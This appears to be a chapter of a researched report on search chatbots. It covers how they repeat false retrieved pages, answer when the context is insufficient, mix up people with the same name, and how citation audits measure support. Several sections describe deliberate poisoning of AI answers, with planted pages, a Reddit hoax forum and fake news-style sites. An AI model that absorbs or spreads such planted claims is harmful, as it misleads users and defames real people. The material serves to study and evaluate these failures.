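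The newer models tested in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* relied on the page even more. Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, the paper's author, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, for example naming the wrong director of a film. Most of the models nearly always repeated the falsehood, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (99.1% of the time), GPT-5.5 (98.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (97.6%).

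Many of the questions were obscure. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of them correctly and Claude 52%, so the models often could not have answered correctly anyway. Another version of the test helps to separate lack of knowledge from reliance on the page by restating the model's earlier answer in the prompt before giving the false sentence. Even when that earlier answer was right, Claude switched to the false one 93.2% of the time, Gemini 96.2% and GPT-5.5 98.2%.

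These rates are far above those in *ClashEval*, but the newer models are not necessarily more likely to accept false text. Wu and colleagues changed one value inside a real passage, so the surrounding text could still contain clues to the original, and some of the new values were ridiculous. Jeripity Venkata used a bare assertion with no surrounding text. He points to a similar gap between two older studies. In one, researchers swapped names in existing passages, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent false passages written for the study, and models followed them about 96% of the time. He attributes the gap to how coherent the false text was, although his own experiment did not vary coherence.

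Models also followed the false sentence less often when they had already given their answer in an earlier turn. In that condition, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, and the rates fell to about 71% for the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers. A search chatbot usually receives its pages before it writes anything, which resembles the condition in which models almost always followed the page.

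The wording of the instructions had the largest effect. Told to use only the document, all five models in the experiment followed the falsehood every time. Told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they behaved very differently:

| Model | Still followed the false sentence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
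| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

The strongest models can therefore resist a false page, but in this experiment they did so mainly because the prompt told them to. The same sentence was false under both instructions.

This makes the instruction a poor remedy for a search chatbot. A model's own knowledge may be wrong, and Claude's was right for only about half of the questions. A model also has no knowledge of recent news, so if it treats every page as unreliable, it will reject true reports along with false ones.

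Facts that change may be a particular problem. In the experiments in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), pages were least able to move models away from their trained answers when the fact changes over time or is disputed. This predicted the effect of a page better than the subject's popularity did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* puts the correlation at −0.27, which is modest. Its own data, mostly settled facts about films and books, showed the opposite pattern, in which popularity mattered and how often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, did not. If the result for changing facts holds for current models, pages are least likely to correct them on the topics where their training goes out of date fastest.

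A search chatbot has to favour the pages it retrieves over what it learned in training, since new information is the main reason to search. As a result, it repeats most of the plausible errors in those pages.

### Pages without the answer

When the page doesn't answer the question, the model can decline, or it can answer from memory or by guessing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often models do each. They first had to define when a page fails to answer a question, because a page can be on the right topic, and even mention the right person, without containing the answer.

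A text counts as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The answer need not be true, so a page with a wrong date is still sufficient for a question about the date. This definition separates pages that lack an answer from pages that give a false one, and a grader can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as the grader, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

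Joren and colleagues then ran about 1,450 questions from three existing collections. The supplied text was often insufficient to answer them. This was true for 55.4% of the questions from Musique, which require the model to combine two to four facts. The paper compares how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved text.

| Model | Declined without text | Declined with text |
|---|---|---|
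| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of the drop is desirable, because some of the texts did contain the answer. But in many cases where the text was insufficient, models gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident.

When the text was insufficient, the leading models still gave the right answer 35% to 62% of the time, and they attempted an answer even more often, since those figures exclude wrong answers. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, or had an even chance of guessing it on a yes-or-no question. In other cases it could combine the text with what it had learned. For example, one question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television comedy. The text listed the actresses but not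 their roles, and a model that had learned about the comedy in training could supply the missing role.

Tests differ on whether a model succeeds when it answers correctly from trained memory rather than from the documents it was given. Joren and colleagues count such an answer as correct. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test for systems that answer from company documents, counts any guess from trained memory as a failure to refuse when the documents lack the answer. In a search chatbot, the answer would be true but unsupported by the search results.

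The models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024, so their rates should not be used for current models, but the behaviour persisted. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) split retrieved text into small pieces and had a model try to answer from each piece separately. This matched the accuracy of the usual method with fewer tokens, but when a piece contained too little information, the model often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, which they identify as a major source of error.

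Blocking every answer for which the grader finds the text insufficient would also discard the 35% to 62% of them that are right. Joren and colleagues instead predicted errors by combining the grader's verdict with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk exceeds a level the operator chooses. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. They also tried retraining smaller models on examples where the right response was "I don't know". The retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Retraining made one of them, Mistral 3, decline more often, but it also gave fewer correct answers.

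## Jokes, planted pages and chatbot text repeated as fact

In the experiments with false pages, researchers wrote the falsehoods themselves and put them into the prompt. On the open web, anyone can publish a false page, and the search may retrieve it. The model can then report the page correctly and still tell the user something false. In the best-documented cases, the false text started as a joke, another chatbot's output, or a page that somebody planted to see whether an AI would repeat it.

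### Jokes taken seriously

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. A user, Juan Buis, asked it how long Google would take to shut it down. Bard replied that Google had already done so, on 21 March, because too few people used it. According to The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023), Bard cited a joke about a shutdown in a comment on Hacker News, a technology forum. Someone else had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the supposed shutdown. Google described this version of Bard as a direct interface to a language model, but the citation suggests that Bard could reach at least some recent web pages.

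Buis posted the reply on Twitter. Sean Endicott wrote about it for Windows Central, a technology site, under a headline that called the reply an "obvious mistake". Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, then asked Bing about Bard. Bing replied that Google had shut Bard down, and it cited Endicott's article.

Bard repeated false information from a web page, while Bing misread a page that was accurate. Endicott recalled in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* (2023) that Bing stopped commenting on the question after about a day. Later it answered correctly, still citing his article.

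In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, for all users in the United States. Within days, one of them advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Morris (2024), in *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, traced the advice to a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier in almost the same words. Anyone who opened the original thread would have seen that it was an old forum post under a username that Morris considered too rude to print, but the summary left out those details.

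Google explained the errors at the end of the month in *AI Overviews: About last week*. The company wrote that the summaries show only information that top search results back up, so they generally don't "hallucinate". It said that failures usually happen because the system misreads the query or a nuance of language on a page, or finds little good information. Its main example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked this before screenshots of the answer spread, and few serious pages discuss it. The summary linked to a page where a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject. Google attributed the glue advice to forums, which contain a lot of useful first-hand information but also sarcasm and trolling.

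The glue and rock answers were not hallucinations in the narrow sense, because each had a source. But Google's system had chosen those sources and presented them as advice. The summaries could also be wrong when the page was accurate. When someone asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the summary listed Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, as graduating in 2005. Morris found that the university's page was about alumni who happened to share presidents' names, so the summary had made a wrong-subject error.

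The examples that spread that month can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people searched for failures on purpose and some faked them. According to Google, the summaries shown in screenshots about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant never existed. Google wrote that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it already showed above some results, but it gave no figure for either. It reported summaries that broke its content policies, for example by being obscene, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure doesn't measure how many summaries were false.

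Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and of forum posts that might mislead, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query. Fortune (2024) reported that the glue answer still appeared at times in June. It also cited an estimate by BrightEdge, a marketing firm, that the share of searches with an AI Overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the estimate, saying BrightEdge had looked at an unrepresentative set of queries.

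### Chatbot text that comes back as a source

In July 2023, Daniel Griffin, who had recently finished a doctorate on web search at the University of California, Berkeley, posted two examples of chatbot hallucination on his blog. He had asked Anthropic's Claude and Inflection AI's Pi to summarise "A Short History of Searching", a supposed 1948 paper by Claude Shannon. Shannon never wrote such a paper, but both chatbots described it with confidence. The request was plausible because Shannon did publish "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" that year.

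In late September Griffin tried the same question on Bing and got his own examples back as fact. Will Knight, a reporter at WIRED, reproduced the result. Knight (2023) reports in *Misinformation Contagion* that Bing described the paper to him as "a seminal work in the field of computer science", with citations that led to the text from Pi and Claude. Bing did not show users that these sources were chatbot conversations. Griffin's post had a disclaimer that the claim was false, but Bing at first seemed to ignore it. Sims (2023) reports in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* that Bard repeated the claim too.

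Accounts differ on which part of Bing was responsible. Sims describes an answer from the chatbot, but Griffin told Knight that the text was highlighted above the ordinary results, where Bing might also show a fact from Wikipedia. Pi and Claude made the paper up, and Bing's ranking promoted their text. If Griffin's description is complete, Bing's own language model may not have written any of it.

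Microsoft corrected the result and told Knight that such content can appear when a user clearly wants it, or when nothing better matches the search terms. Knight then got Pi to summarise an article he had never written, "Google's Secret AI Project That Uses Cat Brains". Griffin linked to the summary from his blog to see whether Bing would pick that up as well.

By 2026, AI tools could produce a website for a fictional business. Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, were close to publishing a story about John Calce, a Texas businessman who had failed for years to fund an oil refinery. They then found a website for another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world, and the reporters briefly feared they had missed a major business.

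Google's AI Overview described Brownsville as a genuine company. When a ProPublica reporter searched for an award the company's website said it had won, a second summary listed Brownsville among the "recent notable recipients". The second summary presumably relied on the same website and so did not independently confirm the first. Brownsville is a real legal entity, but its history, job advertisements and diversity policy appear to be fictional. Someone had made the site that year with Hostinger's AI website builder, which costs $2.99 a month and is advertised with the promise "Appear on Google and AI search automatically". Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it. ProPublica never learned who had made it, or whether it was a fraud or a test that went online by accident.

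### Pages planted on purpose

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, openly planted a false article naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Google's AI soon repeated the claim. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discussed the stunt in February. Despite that title, the chatbots more likely picked up the claim through search than through training, because training a new model takes months and a search can find a new page within days.

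Germain's claim about hot dogs was harmless, but he found other people using the same method for profit. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that some AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study its maker had put online, and that some answers about personal finance drew on sponsored articles.

The false report of Donald Trump's death began with members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers by June. They post absurd falsehoods, hoping that AI systems will absorb them, and reply to each other's posts as if they were true. One of their favourite stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* quotes a post that extended the story to Trump, dated his death to 7 June 2026 and gave Vance's age as 205.

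A website called WKNA49 then ran the story in the style of a news report. Citing unnamed sources, it said that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had recommended a bite from Vance as a way to gain superpowers. Later that month, a user asked the search engine DuckDuckGo "when did trump die of rabies". Its AI feature, Search Assist, gave the date and repeated the story about Kennedy. The answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

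Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but other coverage casts doubt on that. The site's owner may have joined in the joke or copied it without checking. Either way, the site made forum posts look like journalism, so a filter against forum posts, such as the one Google added after the glue answer, would not have stopped the false claim.

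DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", and fixed the answer. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, partly blames the companies that supply DuckDuckGo's models, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The feature's design probably contributed too. Search Assist answers link to only one or two sources, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages, so a single bad page can supply most of an answer.

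Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students, many of them in medicine, how information gets into language models. In this disease, light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them. In spring 2024 her team mentioned it in blog posts and put two papers about it on a preprint server, a site for papers that have not gone through peer review.

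The papers contained many warnings, which she lists in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*. The main author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. Microsoft Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, and Gemini said too much blue light causes it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Some researchers also missed the warnings. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, cited the invented work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic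 Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026.

It isn't clear how much of this happened through search. Osmanovic Thunström was aiming at Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI companies use for training, but she notes that chatbots also use live information from the internet. She saw them pick up her blog posts almost at once, which fits retrieval better than training. The difference affects how to fix the errors, because deleting a page removes it from future searches but not from a model that has already learned it.

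### Why rare questions are the most exposed

Most of these falsehoods were answers to questions that few people ask and few pages discuss. Researchers call such a gap in coverage a data void. Francesca Tripodi, who studies data voids at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told Knight that people could exploit them to spread falsehoods "without that much computer savvy".

A search engine returns the best matches it has, even when they are poor. If someone asks how many rocks to eat, a joke may be the only page that fits, because hardly anyone writes a serious article advising against eating rocks. Thousands of pages explain how long to boil an egg, so a joke on that subject would rank low or appear beside pages that contradict it. Extra pages also made leading models in *ClashEval* less likely to copy a false one.

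A void can also exist within a heavily covered subject. News organisations write about Trump constantly, but before June 2026 they had no reason to report that he had not died of rabies, so the hoaxes were the only pages that matched all the words of the query. The user's question was also worded as if he had died, so pages that treated the death as real matched it even more closely.

A chatbot could often spot false claims using what it learned in training, since any current model can state that rocks are not food. But a search chatbot has to favour the pages it retrieves, so it may still repeat a hoax.

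Google's replies have changed little. In 2024 it told Morris that the bad examples came from "generally very uncommon queries", and in 2026 it told ProPublica that there might not be good information online for "uncommon search terms like these". Both statements are probably true, but Google handles billions of queries a day, so rare questions can add up to a large number even if each comes up only once. People also have good reason to ask them. Someone looking up an obscure company may be about to invest in it or, as at ProPublica, write about it.

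The wording of a question can change which pages a search finds, even when there are plenty on the topic. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026) describes how Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, researchers in Queensland, Australia, tested this with two conspiracy theories. One is the belief that the trails behind aircraft, or "chemtrails", are part of a programme to modify the weather or climate. The other is the belief that 15-minute cities, an urban planning model that puts daily needs within a short trip of home, are a plot to monitor and control residents.

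For each topic, the researchers wrote some neutral queries and some that reflected the conspiracy theory, such as "15 minute city segregation". They took examples from online forums and Google Trends. For a week in January 2026, they collected the first page of Google's results and compared the AI summaries, the sources those summaries linked to, and the ordinary list of links.

Queries with conspiratorial wording produced notably different summaries. Most of these rejected the theory, but often only by labelling it misinformation, without saying why it was wrong. The summaries about chemtrails, the older theory, had fewer problems. Researchers had criticised Google's chemtrail results in 2015, and Google had since demoted the worst of them. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One summary linked to a prominent conspiracy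 theorist's book on Amazon.

The 12.5% depends on a judgement about tone. In Kasianenko and colleagues' example, the summary explains how 15-minute cities differ from "smart cities" and adds that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Some readers would call that a fair description of the critics. The study also covered only two theories, so it is hard to tell whether chemtrails did better because more pages debunk them or because Google had already intervened. Google's reply does support the main finding, however, as a spokesperson said that AI Overviews aim to match web content "to the words in your query".

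Publicity about a chatbot error can fill the gap in search results that led to it. After *Nature* reported on bixonimania in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers. A well-known failure is therefore a poor test question, because the search now finds articles about the failure, and a correct answer is little evidence of how a chatbot will handle the next obscure question.

### What a citation check would catch

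One common way to measure errors is to open each cited page and check whether it supports the answer, but most answers that repeat jokes, planted pages or chatbot text as fact would pass this check.

| Answer | Source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bard: Google has shut Bard down | A joke on Hacker News | Yes |
| Bing: Google has shut Bard down | An article calling this a mistake | No |
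| Bing: Shannon wrote "A Short History of Searching" | Text from Pi and Claude | Yes |
| Google: put glue in pizza sauce | A joke on Reddit | Yes |
| Google: Andrew Jackson graduated in 2005 | A university page about namesakes | No |
| DuckDuckGo: Trump died of rabies | WKNA49 and ABC News | WKNA49 does, ABC News does not |
| Google: Brownsville is a global oil storage company | Apparently the company's AI-built website | Yes |
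| Several chatbots: bixonimania is a real disease | Apparently the invented papers and blog posts | Yes, unless the checker reads the methods section |

The check catches the two answers in which the system misread an accurate page. It passes the answers about glue, the Shannon paper and the oil company. The rabies answer would score full marks for citation recall because the WKNA49 article supports its statements. It would score half marks for citation precision because its other citation, to ABC News, is irrelevant. ABC News is the more trustworthy of the two sources.

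Reporters at ProPublica exposed the Brownsville website by checking its claims against other evidence. They found no trace of its executives. Its Texas phone numbers didn't work, and other sites listed the same numbers for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The domain record led to Hostinger, and the page's source code still contained the AI website builder's message "This feature isn't implemented yet, but don't worry!"

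## Facts attached to the wrong person or band

Search chatbots can attach a fact about one band to another band linked to the same place. In an invented example, a page on the history of a concert hall mentions a speech Adolf Hitler gave there in 1932, after a local brass band had played, and a live album that a rock group called the Grey Herons recorded there in 1974. A chatbot retrieves the page and tells a fan that the Grey Herons once played for Hitler. Real systems make the same kind of mistake.

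Everything on the imaginary page is true, but the answer attributes a fact about the brass band to the Grey Herons. This is a wrong-subject error, like the one about the corded vacuum cleaner in Microsoft's demonstration. When a chatbot repeats a joke or a planted page, the falsehood was already on the web, but here the system creates it from accurate material. In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, Forrester (2026) calls this kind of error "entity conflation". An entity is any person, company or thing with its own identity.

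### Two bands in one search result

In 2023 someone searched Google for Animal Collective, an American experimental pop group, and got results for Anal Cunt, a grindcore band known for deliberately offensive songs. According to Document Journal, Google also credited Anal Cunt with Animal Collective's albums. The bands' shared initials might explain the error, but nobody has established the cause.

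Document Journal linked the error to Google's move to AI-powered search, announced the month before, but conceded that the error's exact origin was unknown. The link is weak, because the user saw search results rather than a chatbot's answer, and Google had mixed people up before it had AI summaries. In an older case, covered by Roger Montti in Search Engine Journal, a Google knowledge panel (the box of facts beside ordinary results) presented an innocent man as a serial killer. Google fills these panels from a database of people and things, and a single wrong link in such a database can give one person another's biography. Wrong-subject errors can therefore occur without a language model, though a language model can repeat one across several fluent paragraphs.

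### Musicians and other people's crimes

A Google AI Overview combined the career of Mike Patton, who sings in the rock band Faith No More, with the court case of another man of the same name. A Reddit user had searched for "Mike Patton allegations", and the overview stated that Patton had faced criminal charges in 2000, which ended in a guilty plea to lesser charges and probation. MetalSucks' *Google AI Goes Full Stupid, Fabricates Disgusting Lie About Mike Patton* explains that the case concerned the other man, who was accused of trying to take a 13-year-old boy across a state line for sex. The overview's next sentence was about Faith No More's firing of a member, and described such conflicts as "distinct from sexual misconduct allegations".

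When MetalSucks repeated the search, Google's summary distinguished between the two men and attributed the confusion to their identical names. That explanation is probably right, but the system generated it from the pages it found the second time, possibly including complaints about the first answer, rather than from a record of what went wrong.

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, lost work over a similar summary. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with an AI Overview and cancelled his concert. It later apologised publicly. According to CKOM, MacIsaac alleges in his statement of claim against Google that the summary listed him as convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. He filed the claim in Ontario in February 2026 and is seeking at least $1.5 million,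 according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

The headline of National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) implies that the convictions were somebody else's. If so, this is also a wrong-subject error. If no such offender exists, the summary was a hallucination in the narrow sense. The damage to MacIsaac is the same in either case, but better matching of names to people could prevent only the first kind of error.

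### How two subjects become one

The error can start with the search. The query about Patton combined his name with "allegations", and if nobody has accused the singer of a crime, the pages that best match both terms are about a different Mike Patton. This is another data void, but the page that fills it is accurate.

Selecting passages can then remove the details that distinguish the two people. A court document might give the defendant's age, home town and middle name only on its first page, then call him "Patton" or "the defendant". If only a later passage is included in the prompt, nothing in that passage shows that the defendant isn't the singer.

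The model also has to write one answer to a question about one person. The singer's name is already in the question and perhaps in most of the retrieved text, so the model is more likely to keep writing about him than to point out a second man. This explanation is an inference, but it fits a summary that moved from the court case to the band's line-up without a break.

A page that mentions both subjects can also cause the error. Upworthy's *A factual Google search about Maria Von Trapp* reports a wrong answer from Google's AI Overview about Maria von Trapp, whose life inspired *The Sound of Music*. While working on an article about her, an Upworthy writer found no sign that she had remarried after her husband Georg died, and asked Google how many times she had married. The AI Overview, which Upworthy quotes, answered that she had married twice, the second time to Hugh David Campbell in 1954.

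Campbell did marry a von Trapp that year, but she was Maria's daughter Eleonore. In the same summary, Maria and Georg had ten children "together", although seven were from his first marriage. Both mistakes are easy to make from a family history, where a few lines may cover the mother, both of Georg's marriages and the children's weddings. Even when all the names and dates are on the page, a summary can get the relationships wrong.

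### The Munich ruling

German courts have examined this kind of error in more detail than most journalists could, because they had the summaries and the cited pages in evidence. The fullest account is the Munich Regional Court I's judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026), though news reports such as *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) date the ruling to 12 June.

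A Munich publishing house runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, a search for that name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview. It began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It included warnings about subscription traps and a firm that kept changing its name to avoid identification. Another summary six days later added surprise invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that customers could not remember.

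The publishers argued that these details came from pages about other companies, unconnected to them. None of the linked pages connected them to those companies. The summary's first source was a law firm's warning about a different company, and it did not mention the publishers. The accusation that the publishers changed names may have come from the same mistake, because a system that treats several firms as one would give that firm all their names. But Google pointed out that people in online forums had also complained about changes to the publishers' names and web addresses.

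Google's main defence was that it ran a search engine, which automatically displayed other people's information. German law treats the operator of an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant in any harm, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Google argued that the publishers' complaint had not shown such a violation. It produced customer reviews describing poor service and paid subscriptions that never arrived, and noted that the summary had since changed. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users could see from the links that the text was based on other people's pages, and knew not to trust AI blindly.

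The court rejected most of this. The summary had its own wording and structure and contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the court treated it as Google's own content and held Google directly liable. The court also found that Google could check such a summary against its source pages without contacting the websites' owners. It was not persuaded by the argument that users can do the checking, and compared them to people who read only the headlines on a front page. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

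One of its arguments applies particularly to wrong-subject errors. Someone defamed on a web page can normally demand that the page's owner remove the statement. The publishers could not do that because the statement wasn't on any page, so without a claim against Google they would have had nobody to pursue.

The court banned eight of the ten statements the publishing house challenged, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. These were interim proceedings, which had a lower standard of proof than a full trial. The court accepted a sworn statement that the firms were unconnected, and Google offered no specific evidence against it. The court did not find that every customer complaint about the publishers was false.

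Google told Xpert.Digital that the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). In mid-June, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as already on appeal, so the ruling should not be read as settled law.

### Aachen and Berlin

The Aachen Regional Court followed Munich on 24 September 2026, in a case about AI Mode, the part of Google's search where users put questions directly to a model. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who was a professor at a university hospital until June. In August a colleague searched for his name with the word "Freistellung" (release from duties). AI Mode answered that the hospital had released him, that a criminal court had convicted him and that he had been through several employment cases. All of this concerned another former university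 professor.

The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also achieved nothing. The court banned three versions of the text, relying on the doctor's sworn statement and its own knowledge that someone else had been the defendant in the criminal trial.

According to Pfitzer, the court also reasoned that Google could easily have discovered the error by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. This is a poor test, because a chatbot may accept an objection whether or not it is justified. Bing also invented further details when Shane corrected it about her blog. Comparing the statements with the source pages, as the Munich court proposed, is more reliable.

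A Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court dismissed the application, reasoning that the search engine merely created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content and did not control the text's content. That is hard to reconcile with Munich's view of who controls an AI summary. But the Berlin case was decided under trademark law, where the question is whether a company uses a brand name in its own commercial communication, and the perfume company did not complain that the summaries had confused it with someone else.

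Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability and cites earlier decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Berlin judgment complicates this pattern. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may decide how far companies are liable for such texts.

### Checking whom a page is about

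A checker who looks only for matching details can miss a wrong-subject error. Someone who opens the document behind the Patton summary and finds the name and the guilty plea may mark the claim as supported. The checker should first establish whom the page is about, using something other than the name, such as an occupation, an age, a town or a company's registered address. It makes sense to ask whether the page supports the claim only if these details fit the person in the question.

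| Answer | Whose fact it was | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| The singer Mike Patton faced charges in 2000 | A man with the same name | Nothing connects the defendant with music |
| Verlagshaus24 lures customers into subscription traps | Apparently another company | The law firm's warning never mentions the publishers |
| A criminal court convicted the doctor | Another former professor | The trial was of a different person |
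| Maria von Trapp remarried in 1954 | Her daughter Eleonore | The bride's first name |

Splitting an answer into atomic claims helps only if each claim identifies its subject. "He pleaded guilty" can't be checked on its own, and "Mike Patton pleaded guilty" is not much better, because the page about the other Mike Patton supports it word for word. The claim to check is that Mike Patton, the singer of Faith No More, pleaded guilty. A model used as a grader needs the same detail, and enough of the page to identify the defendant. If it receives only the extract that misled the chatbot, it may well make the same mistake.

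Phrases such as "also known as" and "in connection with" need their own source. The second Munich summary explicitly described Verlagshaus24 as another name for a different business. To a reader who accepts this, every complaint about the other business seems to apply to Verlagshaus24. A checker who tests this link first may not need to test the other claims.

Too strict a check would reject facts about the right person or company, because people change their names when they marry and companies trade under several names. One of the two claimants in Munich is a subsidiary of the other, so a page about the subsidiary can be good evidence about the group. If a page gives too little information to identify its subject, the checker should record the claim as unsupported and look for a second page, since the details may still be about the right person.

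## The 2023 Stanford audit of citations

Zhao and colleagues counted unsupported passages in 12 of Bing's demonstration answers, but had no total from which to calculate a rate. Liu, Zhang and Liang soon measured rates in a much larger study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They paid 34 people to compare thousands of answers from four search chatbots (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) with the pages the answers cited. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

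The three computer scientists collected the answers between late February and late March 2023. They left out ChatGPT and Bard, which did not cite sources within their answers at the time.

### Queries and annotators

Each system received 1,450 queries. Of these, 700 were questions that people had typed into Google, taken from the NaturalQuestions research dataset. Another 300 came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the Reddit questions were old, and the rest went to the chatbots as soon as someone posted them, so that no system could copy replies from the thread. The remaining 450 were divided equally among essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford ("What are the functions of fashion?"), debate questions written by a language model, and how-to searches such as "age paper using tea".

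Three of the systems answered almost every query. NeevaAI, which showed its answers on an ordinary page of search results, did not answer 22.7% of the queries. Together, the systems gave a little over 5,400 answers.

The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and first had to pass a trial with five answers. They judged each answer in three steps:

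1. They read it without its citations and rated, on five-point scales, how fluent and how useful it was.
2. They removed sentences that needed no citation, such as questions to the user and remarks by the chatbot about itself. Every statement about the outside world stayed in, even "The sky is blue".
3. They opened the cited pages and graded each citation as giving full, partial or no support.

In the third step, annotators were told to first work out what a sentence meant from the question and the rest of the answer, ignoring the citations. They were then to judge whether the sentence would still be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it. Settling the meaning first helps annotators catch wrong-subject errors.

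One person judged each answer, except for a sample of 250 that three people judged. Any two of them agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence, and 82.2% of the time on whether a sentence had full support. This level of disagreement is tolerable for an average over thousands of answers, but it makes any single verdict fairly uncertain.

### The two formulas

Citation recall measures how completely an answer cites its sources:

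citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that need a citation

Citation precision measures how accurate the citations are:

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ all citations in the answer

F is the number of citations that fully support their sentence. P is the number of citations that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the cited pages together support the whole sentence and none of them does so alone. Without P, a chatbot would lose marks for combining facts from two pages when neither page had all of them.

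Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about the fictional Velmar Bridge and cites five pages, A to E.

| Sentence | Cited pages | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Velmar Bridge opened in 1932 and cost £2 million. | A gives only the year, B only the cost | Yes, from A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| Its main span is 310 metres long. | C gives the length, D is about another bridge | Yes, from C | 1 of 2 |
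| Ada Holt designed it after a flood destroyed the old bridge. | E names Holt but mentions no flood | No | 0 of 1 |
| About 9,000 vehicles cross it every day. | None | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. F is 1 (page C) and P is 2 (pages A and B), so citation precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

Oddly, the rule for P can lower precision when an answer becomes better sourced. If page A also gave the cost, it would support the first sentence alone, page B would no longer count, and precision would fall to 40%.

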